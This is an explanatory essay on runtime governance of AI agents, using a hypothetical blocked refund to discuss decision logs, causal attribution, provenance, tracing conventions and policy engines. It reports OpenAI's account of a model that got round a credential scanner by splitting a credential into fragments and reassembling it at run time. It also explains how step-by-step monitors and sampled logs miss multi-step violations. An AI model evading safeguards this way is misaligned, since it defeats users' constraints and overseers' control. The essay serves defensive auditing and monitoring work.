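# Runtime governance of AI systems and the tracing of decisions to interventions

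## What it means to trace a decision to an intervention

Runtime governance is the practice of monitoring an AI system while it operates and intervening in its actions under stated rules. Most current work on it concerns agents. An agent is a language model that is given a task in ordinary language and carries it out through tools, such as database queries, emails or payments, deciding at each step what to do next. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the ordered series of steps in one run an execution path. Each step has a type, an input and an output. A customer-service agent might retrieve a complaint, look up the customer's account, draft a reply, check it against a policy and send it. If given the same task again, it might take different steps. Early steps also affect later ones, because whatever the agent retrieves becomes part of what the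 model reads before its next choice.

A constraint is anything meant to limit what the agent does, such as a sentence in its instructions, a disposition from training, a rule in separate software, or a classifier that scores text for risk. An intervention is one occasion on which a constraint blocks, changes, delays or redirects an output or action. A constraint can be in place for months without an intervention, and some constraints never produce an event that could be logged. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction only changes how likely the model is to propose a forbidden action and can't stop the action if the model proposes it anyway.

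### Before, during and after a run

Testing before release, runtime governance and later audit use different evidence. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on when an agent's failure can be caught, distinguishes three states. Before a run, the only evidence is the plan and the software around the model. During the run, the evidence is the steps the agent has taken so far. Afterwards, it is the complete trace, the stored record of everything the agent did.

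Testers can try an agent on as many practice tasks as they can afford, but the run that later goes wrong does not exist yet. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives some ordinary reasons why practice and deployment diverge: incoming data shift, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent has no single behaviour to verify in the first place. They also stress that many violations belong to sequences. Reading a restricted database may be fine and so may sending an email to an outside address, while the one followed by the other may be a leak. Inspecting either step alone would not reveal it. (Theirs is a conceptual paper, without experiments, and all three list an affiliation with a company, Kyvvu.)

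An auditor can see the agent's whole path, but too late to prevent any of its actions. Runtime governance can stop an action before it executes, but with less information, because nobody yet knows what the action would return. Unlike passive observation, blocking an action also changes the agent's path, so no log contains the path it would otherwise have taken. Anyone who wants to know what the intervention achieved has to compare the trace with that unrecorded path.

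Being able to intervene does not guarantee being able to explain the intervention later. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly concludes that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards, which do not replace the surrounding evidence needed to explain interventions.

### A blocked refund

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent that handles complaints and may issue refunds. The agent works under three constraints. It has a written instruction to be helpful and to prefer store credit to cash where the customer might accept it. A refund rule in software outside the model blocks any refund above 200 unless a member of staff has approved it. A safety classifier scores each conversation for signs of fraud and halts the agent if the score exceeds a threshold.

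A customer reports that her coffee machine arrived broken. The agent proposes a refund of 450. The rule blocks it and returns an error message. The agent then offers 450 in store credit, and the customer accepts. A month later she complains that the shop owed her cash, and somebody has to work out what happened. That investigator would want to know:

- which versions of the instruction, the rule and the classifier were in force, and which of them evaluated the refund;
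- what input each one received, and what result it gave, including the classifier's score if it let the conversation pass;
- what exactly the error message told the agent, and in particular whether it suggested store credit;
- whether the shop would have paid the 450 if the rule had not been there;
- whether the agent would have offered credit anyway;
- why it chose credit, when it could have asked a member of staff for approval or tried three refunds of 150;
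- who set the limit at 200, for what purpose, and whether they meant it to cover faulty goods.

### Record, cause and reason

A good log can show which constraints applied and the versions, inputs, results and messages involved. It has to include the constraints that let the action through as well as the one that blocked it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, keeps "pass" decisions in its log, on the view that letting execution continue is itself a decision. If the shop logs only blocks, the investigator cannot distinguish a classifier that approved the conversation from one that never ran.

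Even a perfect log cannot establish whether the rule changed the outcome. The trace shows that the rule blocked a cash refund and that the agent then offered credit, but the block may not have caused the offer. The instruction already favoured credit, and on another run the agent might have offered it without first proposing a cash refund.

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses the film *Flight* to illustrate the gap between breaking a rule and causing an outcome. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before flying, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff failed to replace a part. An investigator who searched the record for misconduct would quickly find the pilot's and mistake it for the cause. Similarly, a constraint that fires conspicuously may have made no difference to a system's result, which may have depended heavily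 on an instruction that left no event in the log.

Knowing what caused an agent's decision does not establish the agent's reason for it. Suppose an investigator finds that without the block this agent almost never offers credit. In that sense the block caused the offer, but the investigator still doesn't know why the agent offered credit when it could have asked for approval. The agent may have been influenced by the instruction, the wording of the error message, or a tendency to avoid involving staff that it learned in training. It can give an explanation if asked, but a plausible explanation may be false. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, warned that explanations of software risk being "just-so" stories that lend credence to a mistaken account.

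A true reason also doesn't answer the other two questions. An agent might decide against a cash refund because it expects the rule to block one, on a day when the rule's software is switched off. Its reason would be genuine, but the record would show that the rule never ran.

### The but-for test

Questions of cause usually start with the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Datta and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume. To apply the test, the investigator must first specify the outcome. If the outcome is that the shop paid no cash, the rule is fairly clearly a cause, because the classifier had let the conversation pass and the payment would have gone through without the rule.

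If the outcome is the offer of credit, the answer is a matter of probability, because the agent does not behave the same way each time. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, write the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm as a difference:

κ = Pr(harm | the actual path) − Pr(harm | the same path with *p*'s decisions removed or neutralised)

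The same subtraction works for an intervention and an outcome. If the agent offers credit in 90 of 100 runs with the block and in 60 of 100 without it, the block raises the chance of an offer by 0.3. This describes the block's effect in general, but the investigator cannot tell from it whether this particular customer would have received the offer anyway. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that can be approximated from traces and experiments but never observed directly. Replay, which restarts a run from a saved point with one thing changed, is the main way to estimate it.

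The but-for test also has a well-known weakness, which Datta and colleagues mention. It fails when there are independent causes. Suppose the classifier would also have halted the 450 refund. If either the rule or the classifier were removed, the other would still stop the payment, so by the test neither caused the refusal, which is absurd. Layered safeguards, which are otherwise good practice, produce this situation.

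*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes a less familiar failure. In an artificial four-step run, two steps do nothing, one step retrieves a value *a* (0 or 1), and a later tool call produces a value *b*. The outcome is *y* = ½*a* + ½*b*. The tool call copies the retrieved value (*b* = *a*) nine times in ten and inverts it (*b* = 1 − *a*) one time in ten. When it inverts the value, *y* = ½ whatever the retrieval returned. Changing the retrieval on one of those runs, with everything random held fixed, leaves the outcome unchanged because the retrieval's direct effect on *y* and its effect through *b* cancel. A finding of no effect on a single run is therefore weak evidence that a step did nothing.

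Mahale's example also shows that "which step caused this?" can be two questions: where the outcome became inevitable, and which step's own action made the difference. In 60 simulated runs, a method that looks for the first identified the tool call every time, while a method that looks for the second identified the retrieval in 52. Both answers are defensible. In the shop, the block may be where a cash refund became impossible, while the step that made the difference was an earlier lookup that priced the damage at 450 when a replacement part would have cost 150. Mahale claims this divergence only for estimators on a known structure, and how often deployed agents behave this way is an open question. Still, an investigator who reports "the cause" tells the reader little unless she says which question she asked.

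### Traceability and decision provenance

One question on the investigator's list, who set the limit at 200 and why, is not about the run itself. Two older ideas help here. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) observes that automated decisions increasingly come from chains of connected systems, often belonging to different organisations, and that people lose sight of data once it passes from one system to the next. A faulty sensor can cause disruption far away with no visible link back to it. Decision provenance means recording the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects further along the chain. For the refund, it would show where the figure of 450 came from and where the store credit went next.

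Singh and colleagues intended these records for use both at run time and in later investigations. For instance, a system might refuse data whose recorded origin is an unreliable source. They did not claim that provenance solves accountability, and much of the programme is still a proposal. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommender, notes that the literature describes what should be traceable but does not map where provenance breaks down in a working recommender of that size.

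According to Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. A chain of data is not enough, because a trace must connect the mechanical record to the human decisions behind the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes traceability as the ability to link outcomes to design choices, data use and responsible parties. A log entry reading "blocked: amount over 200" is therefore only part of a trace. A full trace would also include a manager's decision to set that limit and her reasons for it.

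That second half is easy to lose. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, an independent preprint, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that developers use to release software and AI systems. No platform's default record identified the full combination that determines an agent's behaviour (model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval and runtime settings) by a digest of its contents, which would change if any part changed. On 16 of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, the default was a version number behind a label that can later be moved to another version. If the shop's log records only "the production version", the investigator may be unable to tell which instruction the agent had read.

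In the 2018 paper, Kroll argued that policy should make a system's assumptions and design choices explicit rather than seek an explanation for each thing it does. This suits the limit of 200, which somebody chose, but it suits the offer of credit less well, since nobody at the shop decided that a blocked refund should lead to one. Kroll could reply that using a system without grounds for thinking it adequate is also somebody's choice, and that person can answer for it. I think that is right about responsibility, but it doesn't help the investigator find out what the block did.

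### Legibility

Legibility here means how well a reader can draw correct conclusions about a system's behaviour from the available records. More disclosure improves legibility only to the extent that it helps readers draw those conclusions.

The idea has a precedent in robotics. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) credits Dragan and colleagues with introducing legibility as a measure of how well a person can tell a robot's goal from a snippet of its movement. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) calls a movement illegible if it delays the observer's correct guess or leads the observer quickly and confidently to a wrong one. The confident error is more dangerous for records because a reader who accepts a neat false story will stop looking, while one who cannot tell what happened will probably continue.

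Tracing a decision to an intervention requires more than reconstructing the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after the run. The shop could meet that standard with a complete trace and still mislead its investigator if the trace ended with the agent's own summary that "policy required store credit". That summary would be false, because the rule required staff approval for a large cash refund and the instruction only expressed a preference. The investigator would be better served by six lines giving the rule's version, the proposed amount, the block and the exact error message than by forty pages that included the false summary.

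Legibility also depends on who is reading. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) is named after the knotted cords of the Inca, which survive although the practice of reading them does not. Tallam, of the company Kamiwaza AI, presents an argument without experiments and proposes testing whether a later reader can recover who the system acted for, under what authority, on what evidence and with what result, without relying on the memory of the people who ran it. An entry such as "blocked by R-17" may be clear to the engineer who wrote rule 17, but once she has left and someone has renumbered the rules, nobody can tell what it means.

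## Recording what the system saw and did

The investigator in the refund case depends on what the shop's software stored on the day. Part of what she needs is the text the model read at each step. The agent's software assembles that text anew each time, and she may have no way to recover it unless something saved a copy.

### The contents of one step

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include a step's time and context as well as its type, input and output. Context covers such things as approvals and the chain of callers. For the step in which the shop's agent proposed a cash refund of 450, these headings cover a fairly long list of items.

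The record begins with the model and its version. Developers often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version answers. A request for "gpt-4" might be answered by "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, published by an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded.

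The record also includes everything the model read: its instructions, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions, any documents it retrieved, and the results of earlier steps, including error messages. Some of this may come from earlier runs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys agents that keep memories, permissions and credentials between sessions, and notes that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call. If the shop's agent had saved a note in March that customers are happy with credit, a trace of the April run without that note would omit a plausible influence on the offer.

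The record also needs to include the sampling settings. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, and settings such as temperature control how random the choice is. OpenTelemetry has fields for temperature and the seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices. Repeating a request with the same seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

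On the output side, the record needs to include the action the agent proposed, the action the software executed, and the result. It also needs to identify the agent, the person the agent acted for, the time, and the parent step, which started the current one.

### Proposed and executed actions

A model only produces text, such as a request to call a shop's refund tool with the amount 450. Other software turns that request into a payment, but a rule may block it or a member of staff may change it first. Suppose a rule blocks the refund and the agent then issues store credit. If the shop stores only executed actions, the trace omits the refund request, and the agent appears to have chosen store credit from the start. If it stores only proposals, the trace contains a refund of 450 that nobody paid. If a rule had instead cut the refund to 200, a single entry reading "refund: 200" would make it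 look as if the agent had chosen that amount.

In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email, and the log contains both actions. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt to send a different email, that the agent then changed the content, and that a person approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy.

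The trace should also record the result in its own entry, because a payment request may time out after it leaves the shop. In that case, the trace should record that the software attempted the refund, without stating whether the money moved.

### Joining steps across tools and agents

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the trace it belongs to, and the identifier of its parent span. When an agent calls a tool, the tool's span lists the agent's span as its parent and keeps the same trace identifier. This also works when one agent delegates part of a job to another, if the software on both sides passes the identifiers along. A reader can then rebuild the run as a tree, even if its steps ran on different machines.

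The conventions for generative AI add further identifiers. A tool call identifier connects the model's request to the tool's execution and result. An agent identifier and version show which agent acted. A conversation identifier groups everything in one session, and OpenTelemetry asks developers of monitoring software to fill it in when it is readily available. Honeycomb, a monitoring software vendor, requires it on every span of a conversation, along with a name for each agent. The names should be unique where several agents work together.

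An identifier is of little use if other software can't read it. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal within the Drupal web-publishing project, describes such a case. Calls by a parent agent and its sub-agents already share a thread identifier, but its format is custom and undocumented, so every dashboard and debugger has to parse it and rebuild the grouping itself. One change to the project introduced a new label that no existing tool reads.

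The defaults matter even more for the investigator. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With those defaults, the shop's record would show that the agent called a refund tool but not the refund amount, and a blocked proposal might leave no entry, since it exists only in the model's output. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with a reference on the span. This is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but someone has to set it up before the complaint arrives.

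The shop would also have to add the decision record, which states which constraints were evaluated and with what result. None of the eight fields listed for executing a tool is for the result of evaluating a rule. These fields date from before June 2026, when the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still marked the conventions as "Development", so names and defaults may change.

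### The refund as a trace

A usable trace of the refund can be short. In the hypothetical example below, every row shares the trace identifier R-81, and a header stores the version of the instruction, the model requested, the model that responded and the sampling settings. A pricing agent handles part of the refund.

| Step | Parent | Time | Actor | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 14:02:07 | Customer | Reports that a coffee machine arrived broken |
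| 2 | 1 | 14:02:09 | Complaints agent, v14 | Asks the pricing agent to value the damage |
| 3 | 2 | 14:02:11 | Pricing agent, v5 | Queries the order database; result: price 450 |
| 4 | 1 | 14:02:15 | Complaints agent, v14 | Proposes a cash refund of 450 (call C-7) |
| 5 | 4 | 14:02:15 | Fraud classifier, v3 | Input: steps 1 to 4; score 0.12, threshold 0.80; pass |
| 6 | 4 | 14:02:15 | Refund rule, v9 | Input: amount 450, approval none; block; message: "Refunds above 200 need staff approval" |
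| 7 | 4 | 14:02:15 | Payment tool | C-7 not executed |
| 8 | 1 | 14:02:19 | Complaints agent, v14 | Proposes a message offering 450 in store credit (call C-8) |
| 9 | 8 | 14:02:19 | Fraud classifier, v3 | Input: steps 1 to 8; score 0.12, threshold 0.80; pass |
| 10 | 8 | 14:02:20 | Message tool | C-8 executed as proposed; message delivered |

The investigator now knows which version of the rule blocked the refund and what input it received. She also knows that the error message mentioned staff approval but did not suggest store credit. Step 7 lets her distinguish a payment that did not happen from one that nobody logged. Nian and colleagues treat that ambiguity as an open measurement problem and suggest explicitly marking when each phase of a run begins and ends.

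However, the parent column does not connect the offer of credit in step 8 to the block two steps earlier. Step 8 has step 1 as its parent, because the complaint started both of the agent's attempts.

### When a record is good enough to audit

Nian and colleagues propose a standard for deciding whether a record like this one is sufficient. They argue that an audit should end in a verdict with five parts:

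V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action in question, *c* the context in which it happened, ν the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, *r* the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the protection that the record has against alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the record, which gives their five dimensions:

- Action recoverability concerns what happened. One measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all, and another is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that lists every refund without its amount does perfectly on the first and badly on the second.
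- Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of the run, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. It counts the phases in the record and measures how much of the run falls into the gaps.
- Policy checkability is the share of rules for which the record permits a definite answer.
- Responsibility attribution is the share of actions that an auditor can follow from whatever executed them all the way back to whoever started the job.
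- Evidence integrity runs from no protection at all up to digitally signed entries, which outsiders can verify.

Policy checkability has the most practical consequence. Checking a rule against a record can show that the rule was complied with, that it was violated, or that the question is undecidable. The paper proves that if a rule needs some field, and no relevant entry contains that field, the rule is undecidable however many events the system logs, a result the authors admit isn't deep. For example, if the shop's software never records approvals, its log can't show whether a refund of 300 broke the rule. Whoever designs the record therefore has to work out first which fields each rule needs.

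This only covers rules that a machine can check, such as "No refund above 200 without approval." It doesn't cover the instruction to prefer credit "where the customer might accept it", because no field in a log shows whether a customer might have accepted credit.

The paper supports its case with three sets of measurements, all from tools the authors built. In the first, Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) and reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64 per cent of the total concerned tools that accept unvalidated input from the model. The authors acknowledge that these possible security flaws do not directly measure auditability, but argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That may be true, but a project could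 validate nothing and still log every call accurately. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

Aegis, a program that runs between a model and its tools, intercepts each tool call before it executes and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval. It then stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The measured delays exclude time spent waiting for a person's approval. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that its authors had selected and wrongly flagged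 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

So delay is a weak reason for not recording both the proposal and the decision on it, at least for simple checks. Aegis is weaker on delegation because it records the session and the component that made the call, but not the full chain of agents behind that call.

The third set concerns how much an auditor could recover if the logs were missing. The method, called implicit execution tracing, slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text units to the right agent. In a harsher test, with every agent identifier stripped out, agent-level attribution was between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, against at most 4.2 per cent for the comparison methods. That is still much too low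 to hold anyone responsible. The signal also has to be embedded when the text is generated, and it cannot restore a missing amount or a rule's decision. The paper therefore presents recovery as a fallback for when logging has failed, not as a substitute for it.

The paper does not include a complete audit that measures one deployed system on all five dimensions and produces a verdict. It also gives no guidance on how high the scores would need to be.

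### What existing systems and benchmarks leave out

The missing connection between the block and the offer of credit is an example of a wider problem that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They represent a run as a graph, which they call execution provenance. Its nodes are pieces of information, such as documents, tool results and messages, and events, such as tool calls and handovers. Its edges record how these relate. They also define a narrower view of the graph, evidence tracing, which covers which information supports, contradicts or contributes content to a claim or action.

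A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the refund case, the error message "Refunds above 200 need staff approval" may have prompted the agent to offer credit, but it isn't a reason to offer credit. The written instruction does support the offer, but may not have influenced it.

Wang and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed seldom combine detailed provenance with more than one purpose, such as debugging, safety or audit. They also found that no benchmark in their catalogue evaluates the complete provenance chain, and that few works report traces protected against tampering. The lack of such a benchmark is probably the most serious of these gaps for anyone choosing a product, because good scores on separate tests of tool use and memory would not show that a system's records connect the two.

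These findings apply only to the works the survey reached. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions. No independent second person checked the coding, and the authors warn that a system's absence from their tables doesn't mean that none exists. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, and these cluster in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and observability, where the survey found the sharpest gaps. Nian and colleagues, judging earlier approaches by their own framework, reached a compatible conclusion from a smaller comparison: no approach covered all five of their dimensions, and retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers rarely appeared as identifiable phases.

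### Watching the run as it happens

Runtime governance also needs a monitor to read the record while the agent is still working. The operator has to decide how much of the record to keep and check, and may sample it, which means keeping only a fraction. If the operator keeps 5 per cent of runs, 19 complaints in 20 will concern a run with no trace. Sampling individual steps is worse for violations that take more than one step, such as a leak that involves a database query and then an email. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of being kept, the operator would have both steps of such a leak once in 400 times.

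It also matters when the software decides what to keep. OpenTelemetry calls for an operation's name when its span begins, so that software can use the name to decide whether to keep the span, but nobody knows yet whether a rule will block the action. Software that waits until a run has finished can keep every run that contained a block, but it has to hold the data from all runs until they finish.

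Even with full coverage, a monitor can miss a violation if it checks one action at a time, because each step can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. Many existing controls block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one, and the model learned to get around such a control. After a scanner blocked an attempt that contained an access credential, the model split the credential into fragments and reassembled it while the program ran, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner.

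OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. This kind of intervention is harder to trace than a blocked refund because a series of actions may have triggered it, rather than a single one. The decision record would have to include the part of the run that the monitor read and what the user then decided. If the record held only the last action before the pause, a later reader might see a harmless command and conclude that the monitor was wrong.

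A monitor also takes time to respond. Nian and colleagues define the delay in detecting a violation as

ADL = t(detect) − t(violate)

where t(violate) is the time of the earliest violating action and t(detect) the earliest time at which the record is sufficient to establish the violation. This is a lower limit on the delay that an operator would experience, since the monitor still has to read the record and somebody has to notice the alert. For the authors, delay has no bearing on whether a system counts as auditable, which is fair enough for an audit after the fact. For runtime governance it matters a great deal. If an agent acts every three seconds and an alert takes a minute, the agent completes about 20 more actions before anyone can respond. A check before execution, like the one in Aegis, avoids that problem for any violation that it can recognise at the time.

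OpenAI gives no figures for its monitor's delay, the share of activity it covers or its false alarms. It does report a test in which staff recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI says the model doesn't always misbehave the same way on a second run, partly because of randomness and partly because staff could not rebuild the environment perfectly. That makes it difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the safeguards. OpenAI has also continued to tune the monitor since then to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The same sequence of actions might therefore trigger a pause one week and pass the next, so an investigator would need to know which version was running.

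## Rules that allow, block or change an action

In the shop's trace, a rule outside the model blocked the cash refund. A policy engine is the software that runs such rules. It intercepts each action the agent proposes before it executes, and either allows or blocks it. For the refund of 450, the engine received the agent's identity, the tool, the amount and the fact that nobody had approved the payment.

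A block by a rule engine is often the easiest kind of intervention to trace, because people wrote the rules down and the engine applies them the same way every time. But several rules may match at once, and the engine may also refuse an action because no rule allows it, so a block may trace back to several rules or to none.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Kaptein and colleagues define each rule, or policy, as a function:

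π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, along with whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner and risk class. P_i is the partial path, meaning everything the agent has done up to step i. s\* is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is a shared state that the engine keeps for the whole organisation, which includes facts such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate policy j.

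Most useful rules are simpler than the notation suggests. The refund rule returns 1 if the amount is above 200 and the path contains no approval, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. When the agent tries to send something outside, a rule against leaks might return a graded score equal to the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read so far, divided by the maximum on the scale. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps and whether an approval has occurred, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

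Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so an auditor who has the same inputs can reproduce the score behind any decision. Some organisations have a second model judge the agent's actions, and the framework treats the judge's answer as one more step in the path. The auditor can reproduce what the rule did with that answer, but not necessarily the answer itself.

The engine combines the results of all the rules into one score:

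v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)

The paper describes v_i as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct only if the policies are independent. If two policies test for nearly the same thing and each returns 0.5, the formula gives 0.75, although the true probability may be close to 0.5.

The combined score also makes blocks harder to trace. Suppose 20 rules each return 0.05 for the same action. The combined score is 0.64, so an engine that blocks above 0.5 would block it, even though each score on its own indicates that a violation is unlikely. Removing any one rule only lowers the combined score to 0.62, so the action would still be blocked and, by the but-for test, none of the 20 rules caused the block. Kaptein and colleagues list this interaction between policies as an open problem. They also say that in the existing implementation, by the company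 Kyvvu, the scores indicate how serious a concern is and nobody has calibrated them against actual violations.

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, blocks it or steers the agent. Steering can mean pausing for a person's approval or adding a hint to what the model reads. In this scheme a block ends the task, so the shop's engine did something closer to steering when it stopped one call and let the agent carry on with an error message in its context. This matters to the investigator because the error message, unlike a block that ends the task, can influence the agent's next choice.

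### Violations that belong to no single step

An information barrier in a financial institution separates the people who advise on confidential deals from the people who trade. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent on the advisory side reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Its permissions allow both actions. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, and the advisory agent now holds that information alongside the restricted data, although neither agent broke a rule of its own.

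To catch this, the engine needs the shared state Σ. When the advisory agent reads the deal data, the engine records that the agent has accessed one side of the barrier. When the same agent proposes an action that involves the other side, the barrier rule returns 1. The record will then show a blocked delegation, but the delegation was no more at fault than the reading. If the agent had contacted the trading side first, the engine would have blocked the reading instead. The entry identifies the step that made the sequence forbidden, which depends on the order of the steps.

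*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each sees only its own spending, both can follow their rules and together exceed the budget by $5,000. Sterling's remedy is a central component that sees the whole state and approves or denies every proposal. When it denies one, it logs which invariant (a condition that must always hold) the proposal would have broken.

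That entry is much better than a bare "denied". But suppose the first agent has already spent its $45,000 when the second applies. The log correctly records the budget as the reason for the second agent's denial, but the second agent would have received its money if the first had not made its purchase. An investigator who reads only the second agent's trace will not find that purchase.

The decision record therefore has to include the copy of the shared state that the engine used. Reconstructing the state later from timestamps may give a different result. In Kyvvu's implementation, updates to the shared state take time to reach every part of the system, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that the implementation may miss violations when many agents act at once. An investigator relying on timestamps might conclude that a rule malfunctioned when it was applied correctly to an out-of-date copy.

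### Triggers and state machines

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and one or more enforcement functions. If every condition is true when the trigger occurs, the engine applies the enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement function asks the user to inspect the transfer before it goes ahead.

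Besides asking the user, AgentSpec can stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model that it has violated a rule and have it plan a correction. The last option is the hardest to trace because the model, not the rule, determines the next action.

An AgentSpec rule is only a few lines long, and a compliance officer could read it, but its conditions are separate functions in ordinary program code. One rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet. Adding "laptop" to that list changes the rule's effect but not its text. A record that stores only the version of the rule's text would not show this change.

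In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), from the model risk team at Barclays, compile rules into finite-state machines. These are programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them when certain events occur. Their example is a bank transfer that needs a second person's consent. The machine starts idle and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If someone with a manager's role approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the sequence. Otherwise it may report a violation.

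A time limit lets a rule respond when an event has not happened. The cause of an intervention may then be a missing event, which appears in the trace only if the software writes an entry when the time runs out.

The paper claims that late events can make the engine miss violations but never report a false one. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer rule. If a manager approves after 50 seconds but a network delay keeps the approval from reaching the engine until 70 seconds, the machine will not have received it in time.

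MI9 can respond to a violation by monitoring the agent more closely, preventing it from making new plans or taking away some of its tools. It can also move the agent into an isolated environment, where tools return realistic responses but the agent's actions have no effect outside. This is a sensible way to watch a suspicious agent without risk. But the trace from that environment could record payments as successful when they never took place, so every simulated result needs to be labelled as simulated.

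The two papers' tests establish very different things. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested their rules on running agents. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and according to their table it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules matched 333 of those. Most of the rest came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw. Without those two categories, the rules matched 91 per cent, consistent with the paper's claim of "over 90%". The researchers then examined the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, including all 24 in a category called "unsafe deserialization".

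For an agent controlling a robot arm, the rules reduced the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 79 per cent without rules. The completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The paper presents this drop as a trade-off for safety, but doesn't separate safe tasks that a rule stopped from those the agent would have failed anyway on a second attempt. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the relevant traffic law in every run with the rules. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average.

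They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code, but one rule meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A good log would correctly trace the refusal to water the plant to that rule, even though the rule itself is wrong.

The evidence for MI9 is weaker. Language models generated the 1,033 scenarios, wrote the governance logs and judged them. MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of violations, compared with 93.98 per cent for a combination of OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. (The text gives the lead as 5.55 per cent, but the figures in the table differ by 5.83 percentage points.) The comparison system received the same stream of events but worked at the level of web, database and tool calls, without MI9's signals about the agent's reasoning.

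"Causal chain clarity", a measure that seems relevant to investigators, is the share of detections that come with a full chain from reasoning through decision and action to outcome. MI9 scored 0.822 against 0.448. However, a model can write a complete chain that is false, and a judge that reads only the scenario and the logs can't easily detect this. Wang, Singhal and colleagues say the framework still needs validation in live systems.

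### When a changed action points to a violation

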